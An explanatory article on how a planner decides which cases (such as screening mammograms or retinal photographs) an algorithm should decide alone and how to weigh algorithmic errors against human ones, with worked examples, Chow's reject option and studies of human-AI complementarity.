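# Weighting algorithmic errors more heavily than human errors, and which cases should still be automated

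## What does a planner decide when a task is partly automated?

Many organisations make the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. They can now partly automate this work by letting an algorithm decide some cases with no person looking at them, while people decide the rest. A planner has to decide which cases go to the algorithm and how heavily to weigh its mistakes compared with a human expert's. Even if the algorithm's mistakes count as several times worse, whether to exclude it altogether still depends on how the errors are spread over the cases. Breast cancer screening is a useful example because the work is repetitive, experts are scarce, and there are already trials of dividing the work between algorithms and people.

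### The terms, in one screening programme

Staff in the German screening programme take four X-ray images (mammograms) of each woman, two of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist, and if it still looks suspicious after that discussion, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at twelve sites. For every 1,000 women screened, the sites recalled about 42 and found cancer in about 6.

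A *case* is one item to decide, here one woman's examination with all four images. Counting errors requires a *reference answer*, the answer that evaluators treat as correct. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, accepted only studies that confirmed cancers from tissue samples and confirmed negative results by at least twelve months without cancer. Other reference answers can be less certain. For photographs of the retina, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used the grade that several doctors gave after discussing the image. An *error* is a disagreement with the reference answer, so a mistake that the doctors and the algorithm share is not counted.

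An error can be a *false negative*, which is a missed disease, or a *false positive*, which is a false alarm. In screening, a false alarm means more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and worry for a woman who turns out to be healthy. The German sites recalled 42 of every 1,000 women, and roughly 36 of those 42 did not have cancer.

The algorithm gives each case a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of disease. Somebody then picks a threshold, and scores above it count as positive. Raghu and colleagues set theirs so that the algorithm referred as many patients as the doctors did, which kept the load on specialist clinics unchanged. Automation also needs a threshold, not necessarily the same one, to separate the cases a machine may close from those a person must see. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish study of past examinations that assigned women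 who scored below a "rule-out" threshold to a stream with no radiologist.

The *planner* is whoever makes that separation, such as a health authority or the directors of a screening programme. The *automated set* contains the cases that the algorithm decides alone, the *human set* contains the rest, and *coverage* is the automated set's share of all cases. In the German study, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them, so coverage was zero. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations, in which case coverage would have been 56.7%.

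The planner also allocates *human effort*, the limited supply of expert time. Two readings for each woman in the German study would total about 924,000, not counting meetings, and a planner can divide readings unevenly between cases. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, so a person still looked at every case.

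Automating a set of cases lets the planner move many more readings to other cases. If the German sites had closed every examination tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading it, they would have freed about 524,000 readings. Giving those to the other 200,000 or so women would have raised the number of readings for each from two to between four and five. The planner could also choose to do fewer readings in total, which a programme short of radiologists might prefer.

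### Who predicts better, and who should get which case

Raghu and colleagues argued that the discussion of AI in medicine had conflated two questions: whether the algorithm or the expert is right more often (prediction), and which cases the algorithm should answer at all (automation). Comparing their accuracy over a whole test set addresses only prediction, and rests on the unstated assumption that the more accurate one will take every case.

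Equal accuracy did not settle who makes the final reading in mammography screening. According to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*, software alone performs about as well as breast imaging specialists, yet a radiologist always makes the final reading, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. "Always" is now slightly too strong, because in a 2026 trial whose abstract the French Institut national du cancer carries, no human read the low-risk examinations.

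The planner's problem can be set out exactly. Let $U$ be all the cases, $g(x)$ the algorithm's error on case $x$, and $f(x,k)$ the human error on that case when people spend $k$ units of effort on it, where a unit may be one doctor's reading. The planner has $B$ units in total. Raghu and colleagues asked for the automated set $S$, the human set $T$ and the efforts $k_x$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x,k_x), \qquad \text{with } \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B.$$

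If $S$ is empty, people do everything and the planner only allocates their time. If $S$ is the whole of $U$, the algorithm does everything. Any other choice divides the work between them. Since the planner can choose either extreme, the best choice of $S$ never has a higher total error than the better of the two extremes.

That guarantee is easy to make because it assumes a planner who knows $f$ and $g$ for every case. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved that such a planner, given an algorithm and a cap on the share of cases that people can take, should give people the cases where the algorithm's expected error exceeds the human one by more than a cut-off. They also pointed out that nobody can compute this difference for a new case, because it depends on the correct answer, which is still unknown, so they trained a second model to approximate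 the rule. How much of the theoretical gain a planner gets therefore depends on how accurate such estimates are. They also showed that an algorithm trained to answer every case may be the wrong one when people take some of the cases, because its performance on those cases no longer matters.

A retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues compared the three arrangements on screening examinations. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Radiologists and AI* that the software alone caught 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, while an average radiologist without help caught 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the software cleared the apparently normal cases and radiologists read the rest, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.4%. A planner who asked only whether the software or the radiologist predicts better would have dropped the software. In the divided arrangement,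 however, the software also assisted the radiologists while they read, so some of the improvement may have come from that help rather than from the division.

### Who erred, and what kind of error it was

The sum above treats all errors alike. A planner may want to weight them, and there are two quite different grounds for doing so.

A planner can weigh errors by their kind, which is familiar, and by who made them, which is less so. As Ciurescu and colleagues note, a missed cancer presents later and worse, while a false alarm leads to further tests and anxiety. Most people would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, whoever was reading the images. A planner may also hold that a missed cancer is worse if a machine missed it than if a radiologist did, though the woman and the tumour are the same. The *error weight*, λ, expresses this second attitude as the number of human errors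 that the planner counts as equal to one algorithmic error. If λ = 1, they count the same.

Some invented figures keep the two apart. Suppose that a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, and that λ is 3. With a radiologist's false alarm as the unit, the planner's price list is:

| | A person erred | The algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1 | 3 |
| Missed cancer | 20 | 60 |

The factor of 20 between the rows is a medical judgement that affects the threshold for calling an image suspicious, whether or not a clinic uses an algorithm. The factor of 3 between the columns does not change that judgement, but it affects which cases go to the algorithm. A planner who is unsure which factor is influencing a decision can compare the same mistake, with the same outcome, made by a person and by the algorithm. If the planner judges the two differently, λ is not 1.

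In screening, it is easy to confuse the severity of an error with λ, the weight given to algorithmic errors relative to human ones. An algorithm that may only clear cases as normal can never raise a false alarm in the cases it handles, so every error it makes there is a missed cancer. Its errors will therefore look more serious than the radiologists' mix of misses and false alarms, even to a planner with λ = 1. Raising λ for that reason would count the severity of a missed cancer twice. Raghu and colleagues instead suggested a higher weight because errors may be harder to identify and correct once a process is automatic, and because the people who receive the results may prefer human output.

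### From the reject option to the planner's problem

The idea that a machine should answer only some of its cases is much older than medical AI. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the two papers in which the engineer C. K. Chow gave the idea a mathematical form. In 1957 Chow was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed on cheques and other business documents. His system could name the character or reject the item as ambiguous. He assigned each outcome a penalty, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. The penalty could also vary with the kind of misreading, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. The model could therefore weight errors by kind but not by who made them, because only the machine made errors in it.

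Chow's second paper, of 1970, gave a simple rule for when a machine should reject a case instead of answering. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of $t$. If the machine's best guess has probability $m$ of being right, answering has an expected loss of $1 - m$, so the machine should answer when $1 - m$ is at most $t$ and otherwise reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the version with two possible answers. With a rejection loss of 0.2, the machine answers "positive" when the probability of a positive exceeds 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects the case in between.

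As errors become rarer, preventing each further one requires more rejections. Chow proved that $t$ is also the number of errors prevented per additional rejection at the margin: at $t$ = 0.2, five further rejections prevent about one error, and at $t$ = 0.01 it takes a hundred. In Chow's scheme, rejected items go to a rescan or to manual inspection. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, later complained that every item rejected by a reading machine of this type means more typing by hand, which is the labour the machine was supposed to save.

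Chow's 1957 paper in Agrawala's volume describes an "error-free system" that identifies a character only when no other character could have produced the signal, and rejects everything else. This works if the noise in the printing and the reading has firm limits. If the noise follows a bell curve, which has no limits, any signal could in principle have come from any character, so an error-free machine would have to reject every cheque. Chow's system was error-free because of assumptions about noise, whereas a *zero-error subset* in the modern sense is something weaker, a group of cases on which an algorithm made no errors in a given test.

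Chow's line of work continues as selective classification. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) fix a target accuracy and minimise the number of cases left undecided. But this work mostly leaves out how well people handle those cases, which a planner also needs to consider. Okati and colleagues observed that most earlier research on machines that defer assigns a constant penalty to each case passed on, and doesn't include a human expert whose prediction might be wrong.

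In 2019, Raghu and colleagues put the expert's errors back into the calculation, which can change the advice. Suppose the algorithm has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred image. With $t$ = 0.2, Chow's rule passes the image to a person. But if the available doctors would misread it 40% of the time, a planner who wants to minimise errors should leave it with the algorithm, unless extra readings would bring the doctors' error rate below 30%. Raghu and colleagues then multiplied the algorithm's part of the total error by λ, so that a planner could divide the cases and weight machine errors more heavily in the same calculation.

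If an algorithm must take every case and makes any errors at all, a large enough weight λ on its errors will always rule it out. But if it makes no errors on a sizeable group of cases, λ has nothing to multiply there, and no finite λ removes the reason to automate that group. This argument is useful to a planner only if such groups exist beyond a single test and the planner can identify them before anyone knows the answers.

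## Why can a comparison of averages give the wrong answer?

An invented task has 10,000 cases in three groups. One person reads each case, and every error counts the same, so λ = 1.

| Group | Cases | Algorithm's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 150 | 300 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 250 | 210 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | 550 (5.5%) |

People make 40 fewer errors than the algorithm on the hard cases. A planner who looks only at the bottom row will miss this and automate everything, because the algorithm's 4% error rate is lower than people's 5.5%. If people take the hard cases and the algorithm takes the other two groups, the total is 0 + 150 + 210 = 360 errors, or 3.6%, which is lower than either achieves alone.

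The same arithmetic works for any set of groups. If the algorithm makes $a_i$ errors in group $i$ and people make $h_i$, then giving each group to whoever does better there produces

$$\sum_i \min(a_i, h_i)$$

errors. This sum is smaller than both totals whenever the algorithm does better in at least one group and people do better in at least one other. The two averages don't reveal whether that is so.

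Averages can also make a useful algorithm look useless. Suppose the algorithm makes 450 errors on the hard cases instead of 250. Its total rises to 600, or 6%, so a planner who compares averages will now reject it in favor of people, who make 550 errors. But if the algorithm handles only the easy cases and people handle the hard ones, the total is still 360 errors.

Comparing averages sometimes gives the right answer. If people made 260 errors on the hard cases, the algorithm would be better in every group, and full automation would produce the fewest errors as long as each case got one reading.

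However, people don't have to stick to one reading per case once the algorithm has taken over 9,000 of them. The planner could give each hard case three readings and take the majority answer. If every doctor has a 21% chance of misreading any hard case, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.21)^2(0.79) + (0.21)^3 \approx 0.114.$$

That would cut the errors on the hard cases from 210 to about 114, and the total to 264. The gain will usually be smaller, because real doctors tend to misread the same images. If they all misread the same 210 cases, extra readings would not reduce the errors. On an image that most doctors misread, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong than a single reading. To estimate how many errors the freed effort would prevent, a planner needs several doctors' readings of the same cases.

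### The retinopathy study of 2019

Raghu and colleagues had such data for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but it remains a leading cause of blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the retina from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. The study reduced the grades to whether to refer the patient.

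The algorithm was a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. Each training photograph typically had grades from one to three doctors. The test set was much smaller, but each of its photographs had many individual grades, as well as an agreed (adjudicated) grade that served as the reference answer.

To compare the doctors and the algorithm on each photograph, the researchers needed an error probability for both. For the doctors, this was the share who disagreed with the adjudicated grade, so if two of eight disagreed, it was 25%. The algorithm gives a photograph the same score every time, and its scores were not reliable as probabilities, so the researchers kept its ranking of the photographs fixed and varied the cut-off. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew one doctor's grade at random for every photograph, counted how many of those grades meant "refer", and had the algorithm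 refer the same number from the top of its ranking. The algorithm's error probability for a photograph was the share of rounds in which its answer contradicted the adjudicated grade.

These two probabilities measure somewhat different things. The doctors' reflects disagreement between people, while the algorithm's reflects how close a photograph is to the cut-off. A photograph far from the cut-off gets the same answer in every round, so the algorithm's error probability for it is either 0 or 1.

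The algorithm more often had the lower error probability, but the doctors had the lower one on about 5% of the photographs. The doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of all photographs and the algorithm on 4%. Dividing the work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Replacing the doctors would have prevented about 1.5 errors per 100 photographs, and dividing the work prevented about half an error more.

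To decide which photographs to automate, the researchers ranked them by a triage score, an estimate of how much better the algorithm would do than the doctors. They automated a share from the top of the ranking, spread a fixed number of doctors' grades evenly over the rest, and repeated this for different shares. The improvement came partly from giving doctors the photographs on which the algorithm was weak and partly from the extra grades those photographs received. The extra grades were real ones from the data, so they included any mistakes the doctors had in common.

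The researchers reconstructed the divided arrangement from existing grades, so no doctor actually worked in it. They also chose the best share using the same photographs on which they measured the errors, which may make 3.5% slightly too favourable. But a range of shares did better than both extremes, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular share. Errors fell much further when the researchers ranked the photographs by the true difference in error probability, which a planner could never know in advance. A better triage score might therefore have helped more than a slightly more accurate diagnosis.

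They then measured how far down the ranking the algorithm could go before its first error. This zero-error subset contained 35% of the photographs when they were ranked by the algorithm's own uncertainty, and 44% when they were ranked by separately trained predictors of error. The algorithm had been trained three times, and none of the three versions made an error in these subsets. The average error was 4%, but the errors were very unevenly distributed, with none on more than two-fifths of the photographs.

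The researchers repeated the analysis on a second set of photographs, which had grades from many doctors but no adjudicated grade. They used half of each photograph's grades to produce a reference answer and the other half to represent the doctors. The algorithm's error was now about 10%, and doctors did better on around 10% of the photographs. Dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors again did better than giving all of it to either. But the zero-error subsets shrank to 24% of the photographs when chosen using the algorithm's own uncertainty, and to 10% when chosen using the trained predictors.

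Raghu and colleagues attribute the general decline to noisier reference answers, since the doctors disagreed more on this set. That is plausible, because the algorithm can be right about a photograph and still be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. The drop to 10% occurred because, in one of the three training runs, two misjudged photographs appeared about a tenth of the way down the ranking. Allowing those two errors increased the subset to 20%. Two errors can therefore halve the size of a zero-error subset while barely affecting an average.

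Rudnicka and Owen (2025) later ran a much larger test of retinopathy software, evaluating eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. According to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*, the systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of disease that might need treatment, and over 95% of proliferative disease, the most advanced kind. But the programme's own graders supplied the reference answers, so every disagreement counted as the system's error, and the evaluation could not identify visits where the software was right and the graders were wrong. A planner dividing the work between software and graders needs to know about those visits as well as the ones where the software was wrong.

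### Do people and algorithms err on different cases?

In breast imaging, doctors and algorithms often fail on different cases, so choosing between them case by case could work better than always using the one with the better average. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) covers 454 cancers that appeared in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. From the mammograms, radiologists and software both detected 205 of the cancers, the software alone detected 66, the radiologists alone detected 38, and both missed 145. The software detected more overall (271 against 243), but a clinic that relied on it alone would have missed the 38 that only radiologists detected. These figures cover only women with cancer, so they leave out false alarms, which could change the comparison.

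Software and people also miss different kinds of cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), software missed 8 of 95 cancers, and at least one of the human first readers missed 15. Six of those 15 were lobular cancers, which often form no distinct lump, while seven of the software's eight appeared as masses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compares 26 cancers on which software and people disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers that software missed and 21 mm for those that people missed.

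Such small numbers give only a rough picture. Also, not every difference is useful for dividing the work. A planner can't send the small tumours to radiologists, because nobody knows a tumour's size before it is found. The planner needs a feature known beforehand, such as breast density or the algorithm's score.

A study of bowel examinations gives a real example of an algorithm that loses on average but is often right where doctors are wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed data on 21 endoscopists who diagnosed 504 video clips of lesions, first alone and then with the software's answer in front of them. The doctors alone were right in 77% of their readings, and the software in 73%. Their counts imply the following split:

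| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 63% | 14% |
| Doctor wrong | 10% | 13% |

A planner comparing averages would reject the software and lose its correct answers in the 10% of readings where the doctor was wrong. Someone who always knew when to trust the software over the doctor would have been right in 87% of readings. The doctors, who had to judge this themselves after seeing the software's answer, were right in 80%.

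Some disagreement of this sort would arise even if the errors had no pattern. If the doctors' errors were independent of the software's, the software would be right and the doctor wrong in about 17% of readings (0.23 × 0.73). The actual figure of 10% is lower because both tended to fail on the same clips. It also includes slips that a doctor might not repeat the next day, which don't help a planner identify a group of clips to assign in advance. Campagner and colleagues also examined six other clinical datasets, but five used simulated software and so provide little evidence about where a real system's errors fall.

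Doctors and language models also miss different diagnoses. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written case descriptions to five language models, four of which did better than the average doctor. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor still named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When the doctor left it out, the models named it in 31% to 51%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses, so doctors may now account for a smaller share of the diagnoses that only one of the two catches.

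### Where people know something that the algorithm doesn't

An expert with a worse average may still have information that a better algorithm lacks, for example from examining the patient. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to look for it. They search for a group of cases $S$ that the available algorithms cannot tell apart. In such a group, every algorithm $f$ satisfies

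$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $X$ is the information that the algorithm receives, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\alpha$ is a small number. In other words, within the group, no algorithm's answer has more than a slight linear relation to the outcome. If the expert's answers do vary with the outcome there, the expert is contributing something that these algorithms do not. The researchers proved that a simple prediction based on the expert's answer then has a lower mean squared error than any of the algorithms. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's answer and the outcome, minus an allowance of $2\alpha$.

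They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists was the reference answer, and three other radiologists were compared with eight algorithms from a public competition. Over all 500 images, there was no significant difference between the radiologists and the algorithms. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 images as "disease", so none of them could separate sick patients from healthy ones in that group.

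The published rates imply that 106 of those 148 patients, or 72%, had the disease. Of the patients the first radiologist judged diseased, 79% had it, compared with 49% of those judged healthy. The radiologist could therefore partly separate patients whom none of the algorithms could tell apart, even though the radiologist and the algorithms all used only the X-ray.

Alur and colleagues concluded that radiologists outperform the algorithms on this group. They do on the paper's measure, a correlation on which anyone who gives the same answer to every case scores zero. But the radiologists didn't make meaningfully fewer errors than the algorithms. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors on the 148 images, and each algorithm made 42. Compared with the algorithms, the first radiologist would have spared 18 healthy patients a false alarm but missed the disease in 17 others. A planner who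 considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm shouldn't simply replace the algorithms' answer with the radiologist's. The radiologist's opinion could still help in other ways, such as deciding which patients to test further first.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) found a group of emergency patients for whom doctors' judgment was more useful for the decision itself. The study looked at 3,617 people with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had either admitted to hospital or sent home. An admission counted as correct if the patient had a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors' decisions were correct 55% of the time. A simple rule, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse and admits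 everyone who scores above seven, was correct 79% of the time. But the rule missed 27% of the patients with a bad outcome, while the doctors missed only about 1%, so whether the rule did better depends on the kind of error.

The researchers sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could not predict the outcome any further, and found that the doctors' decisions still carried information about the outcome. They then considered every arrangement in which each group was admitted, discharged or left to the doctors. One arrangement automated 86% of decisions and left a single group to the doctors. It reduced unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of patients without a bad outcome, but it also reduced admissions of patients with a bad outcome from 99.7% to 97.4%. The guideline minimum is 99%, so a hospital probably couldn't adopt this arrangement.

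A much more cautious arrangement automated only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of decisions, by admitting everyone in it. The doctors had also admitted everyone in that group, so their decisions took time without changing the results. When the researchers added the doctors' judgment to the predictions for all seven groups, the overall improvement was not statistically significant. An expert's information may be valuable in one group but hardly change the average.

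### Knowing whom to believe

In the 10,000-case example, the planner knew the error counts for each group. On a new case, the planner has to infer whether the human or the algorithm is more likely to be right. Recent experiments show how much of the possible gain can be lost at that step.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and language models 3,957 tasks that resemble the work of checking AI systems, such as recognising an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of tasks, and one of the models was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of tasks, and only the model on 15.5%. Using whichever side was right on each task would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the model alone. This gain over the better side always equals the share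 of tasks that only the less accurate side gets right.

The researchers then tested rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, the rules did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better side, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results. They had chosen tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so the possible gain of 12.7 points is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work. Even a smaller gain may be just as hard to achieve there.

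The possible gain also shrinks when one side is far more accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model was right on 68.9% of questions and people on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the best rule gained 0.4 points. The model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong, and on the deception tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The people were members of the public, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors. In the retinopathy study, error rates were much closer, at 5.5% for doctors and 4% for the algorithm, and a trained triage score did achieve a gain.

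Better confidence estimates would help, but they can't guarantee a gain by themselves. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assumed that the human and the algorithm both report perfectly calibrated probabilities, so that when either one gives cases a 90% chance of disease, exactly 90% of those cases have it. They proved that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities into a yes or no will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

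Calibration isn't enough to decide whether to follow the algorithm or the doctor. Suppose an algorithm gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of disease, and 90 of them have it. A doctor is 70% sure that the other ten are healthy and is right about all of them, but is wrong often enough on other patients for 70% to be accurate overall. A rule that follows whichever is more confident will get all ten wrong. Both confidence levels are correct on average, but the planner can't infer from them how often the algorithm and the doctor are right when they disagree. To learn that, the planner needs past cases with both answers and the correct one, which Raghu and colleagues had for their photographs.

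The theorem has one exception. When a calibrated algorithm gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is always right, so people can at best equal it, and a planner can automate those cases without estimating human error. The same is true of any group of cases on which the planner is sure the algorithm makes no errors. Even 99% confidence isn't enough, because the algorithm's few errors might all be on cases that people would get right.

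## What does a heavier weight on algorithmic errors change?

With the error weight λ, the sum that Raghu and colleagues asked the planner to minimise becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x,k_x), \qquad \text{with } \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B.$$

As before, $S$ is the automated set, $T$ the human set, $g$ the algorithm's error, $f$ the human error with $k_x$ units of effort, and $B$ the total effort. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) lists liability, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation among the consequences of an automated error, and any of these could be greater when no person looked at the case.

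Suppose a planner considers only two options: giving every case to the algorithm or giving every case to people. The weighted error total is $\lambda \sum g$ for the algorithm and $\sum f$ for people, so the planner chooses people once λ exceeds $\sum f / \sum g$. In the retinopathy study, doctors were wrong on 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on 4%, so the threshold is 5.5/4, or about 1.4. A planner who thought an algorithmic error 1.5 times as bad as a doctor's would therefore give every photograph to the doctors, even though the algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

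Dividing the work between doctors and the algorithm can still be better than using doctors alone when algorithmic errors are weighted more heavily. The division had an error rate of about 3.5%, compared with 5.5% for doctors alone. Even if the algorithm had made all of the division's errors, its weighted error rate would stay below 5.5% until λ reached about 1.6. If the algorithm had made half of them, the limit would be about 2.1. A planner can raise the limit further by choosing a new division for each value of λ.

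### The rule for a single case

The cases compete for the same pool of effort, so a planner can't settle one without thinking about the others. A price on effort gets around this. Let μ be the number of errors that one more unit of effort would prevent if people spent it elsewhere. Spending $k$ units on case $x$ then costs $f(x,k)$ on the case itself plus $\mu k$ on the others. Automating the case costs $\lambda g(x)$ and uses no effort. The planner should therefore automate it when

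$$\lambda g(x) < \min_{k} \, [\, f(x,k) + \mu k \,].$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the case when people give it the best amount of attention, neither too little nor too much.

To find μ, the planner guesses a value, applies the rule to every case and adds up the effort. If the total is more than $B$, μ was too low. If people have time left over that could reduce weighted errors, μ was too high. Once the total equals $B$, no other division of the cases has fewer weighted errors without requiring more effort. Such a division would have a lower sum of weighted errors plus μ times effort, and the planner has already minimised that sum.

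This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which is usually taught for smooth functions. According to *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, it works for any functions, which matters here because readings come in whole numbers. Any solution it produces is a true optimum, but it doesn't always produce one. For example, if 5,000 identical cases all switch from the algorithm to people at the same μ, the total effort may jump past $B$, and the planner then has to split the group.

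With one reading per case, the rule gives a case to people when $\lambda g(x) - f(x,1)$ exceeds μ. The cut-off that Okati and colleagues derived is the special case where λ = 1. Their cut-off falls to zero when there are enough people for every case on which people do better.

In practice μ changes from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a system in which a language model can answer a question or pass it to a queue of experts. They proved that the language model should pass a question on only when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the marginal cost of a review, which includes the delay to other questions. If the experts finish one question per round with probability $q$, and each waiting question costs $h$ per round, then adding a question behind $b$ others costs $h(b+1)/q$ in waiting, even if no more questions arrive.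 The tenth question in the queue therefore adds ten times the waiting cost of the first.

They also tested a rule that ignored the queue, using questions from medical exams. It did about as well as theirs when the experts could finish each question before the next one came, and much worse when they couldn't. For a planner, this means a heavier weight partly offsets its own effect. It moves cases to people, which lengthens their queue and raises μ, so some of the cases go back to the algorithm. The model probably overstates the benefit of sending cases to people, though, because its experts are always right.

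The weight also changes which cases the planner should automate first. Raghu and colleagues ranked photographs by an estimate of $f - g$, which is the right order when λ = 1. For other weights, the order should follow $f - \lambda g$. Suppose people misread one image 30% of the time and the algorithm misreads it 2% of the time, while on a second image the figures are 5% and 0.1%. At λ = 1 the first image is the better one to automate, because the algorithm's advantage is 28 points against about 5. At λ = 20 the first image scores 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 and the second scores 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so only the second is worth automating. As λ grows, the ranking depends more on the algorithm's error and less on people's, so a planner with a heavy weight needs a very good estimate of where the algorithm errs but only a rough one of how often doctors do.

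### The 10,000 cases with a weight

In the invented task from the previous section, the algorithm made 0, 150 and 250 errors on the easy, middle and hard cases, and people made 40, 300 and 210. Suppose again that each human case gets one reading and spare readings have no other use, so μ = 0. The planner then automates a group when λ is below its *break-even weight*, which is the number of human errors in the group divided by the number of algorithmic errors. For the hard group this is 210/250, or 0.84, so people already read those cases at λ = 1. For the middle group it is 300/150, or 2. The easy group has no break-even weight, because the algorithm makes no errors there.

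| λ | Weighted cost: algorithm does everything | Weighted cost: people do everything | Weighted cost: best division | Actual errors in the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 550 | 360 | 360 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 550 | 435 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 550 | 510 | 510 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 550 | 510 | 510 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 550 | 510 | 510 |

At λ = 10, a planner who looks only at the totals compares 4,000 weighted algorithmic errors with 550 human errors, so she gives every case to people and accepts the 550 errors. A planner who looks at each group separately automates the easy one, which frees 4,000 readings and leaves 510 errors. Raising λ to 100 changes nothing for the second planner, because the algorithm makes no errors on the cases she automates.

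The same thing happens with any set of cases. For a given μ, raising λ increases the left-hand side of the rule where $g(x)$ is above zero and keeps it at zero where $g(x) = 0$, so cases can leave the automated set but none can join it.

### What the weight costs in errors

When λ passes 2, the middle group moves from the algorithm to people, and the number of actual errors rises from 360 to 510, as the last column of the table shows. The weighted sums don't show this increase. The planner avoids 150 algorithmic errors but accepts 300 human ones. If each case were a patient, 150 more patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

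There is a general formula for this. A case changes hands when the human error on it is λ times the algorithmic error. Avoiding one more algorithmic error therefore means accepting λ human errors, and the total rises by

$$\lambda - 1.$$

At λ = 2 the planner accepts one extra error for each algorithmic error avoided, which matches the 150 above. At λ = 10 the planner accepts nine. Raising λ slightly above 1 adds few errors, because the first cases moved from the algorithm to people are ones where both do almost equally well. Choosing a large λ just to be safe can produce many more wrong answers.

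When λ passes about 1.4, the planner who compares only totals switches from full automation to none, and errors rise from 400 to 550. At the same weight, the planner who divides the cases still makes only 360 errors.

### What freed readings are worth

On many easy cases people make no errors either. Both error terms are then zero, and the rule reduces to $0 < \mu k$. The only reason to automate such a case is that people could do something useful with the time saved. If they couldn't, the planner would be indifferent between automating the case and leaving it to a person.

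In the example, the planner has 4,000 spare readings at λ = 10. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, using these readings could cut total errors from 510 to about 364. Giving each hard case two more readings uses 2,000 of them and cuts the errors on those cases from 210 to about 114, as in the previous section. The other 2,000 can give 1,000 of the middle cases two more readings each. People misread 6% of those cases, and a majority of three would misread about 1%, which prevents another 50 errors.

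That is nearly the 360 errors of the unweighted division, but the comparison understates the errors the weight adds, because a planner with λ = 1 has 9,000 spare readings and can use them too. In the previous section, using just 2,000 of them brought the total down to 264 errors. If the doctors all misread the same images, the weighted planner is back at 510 errors and the unweighted one at 360.

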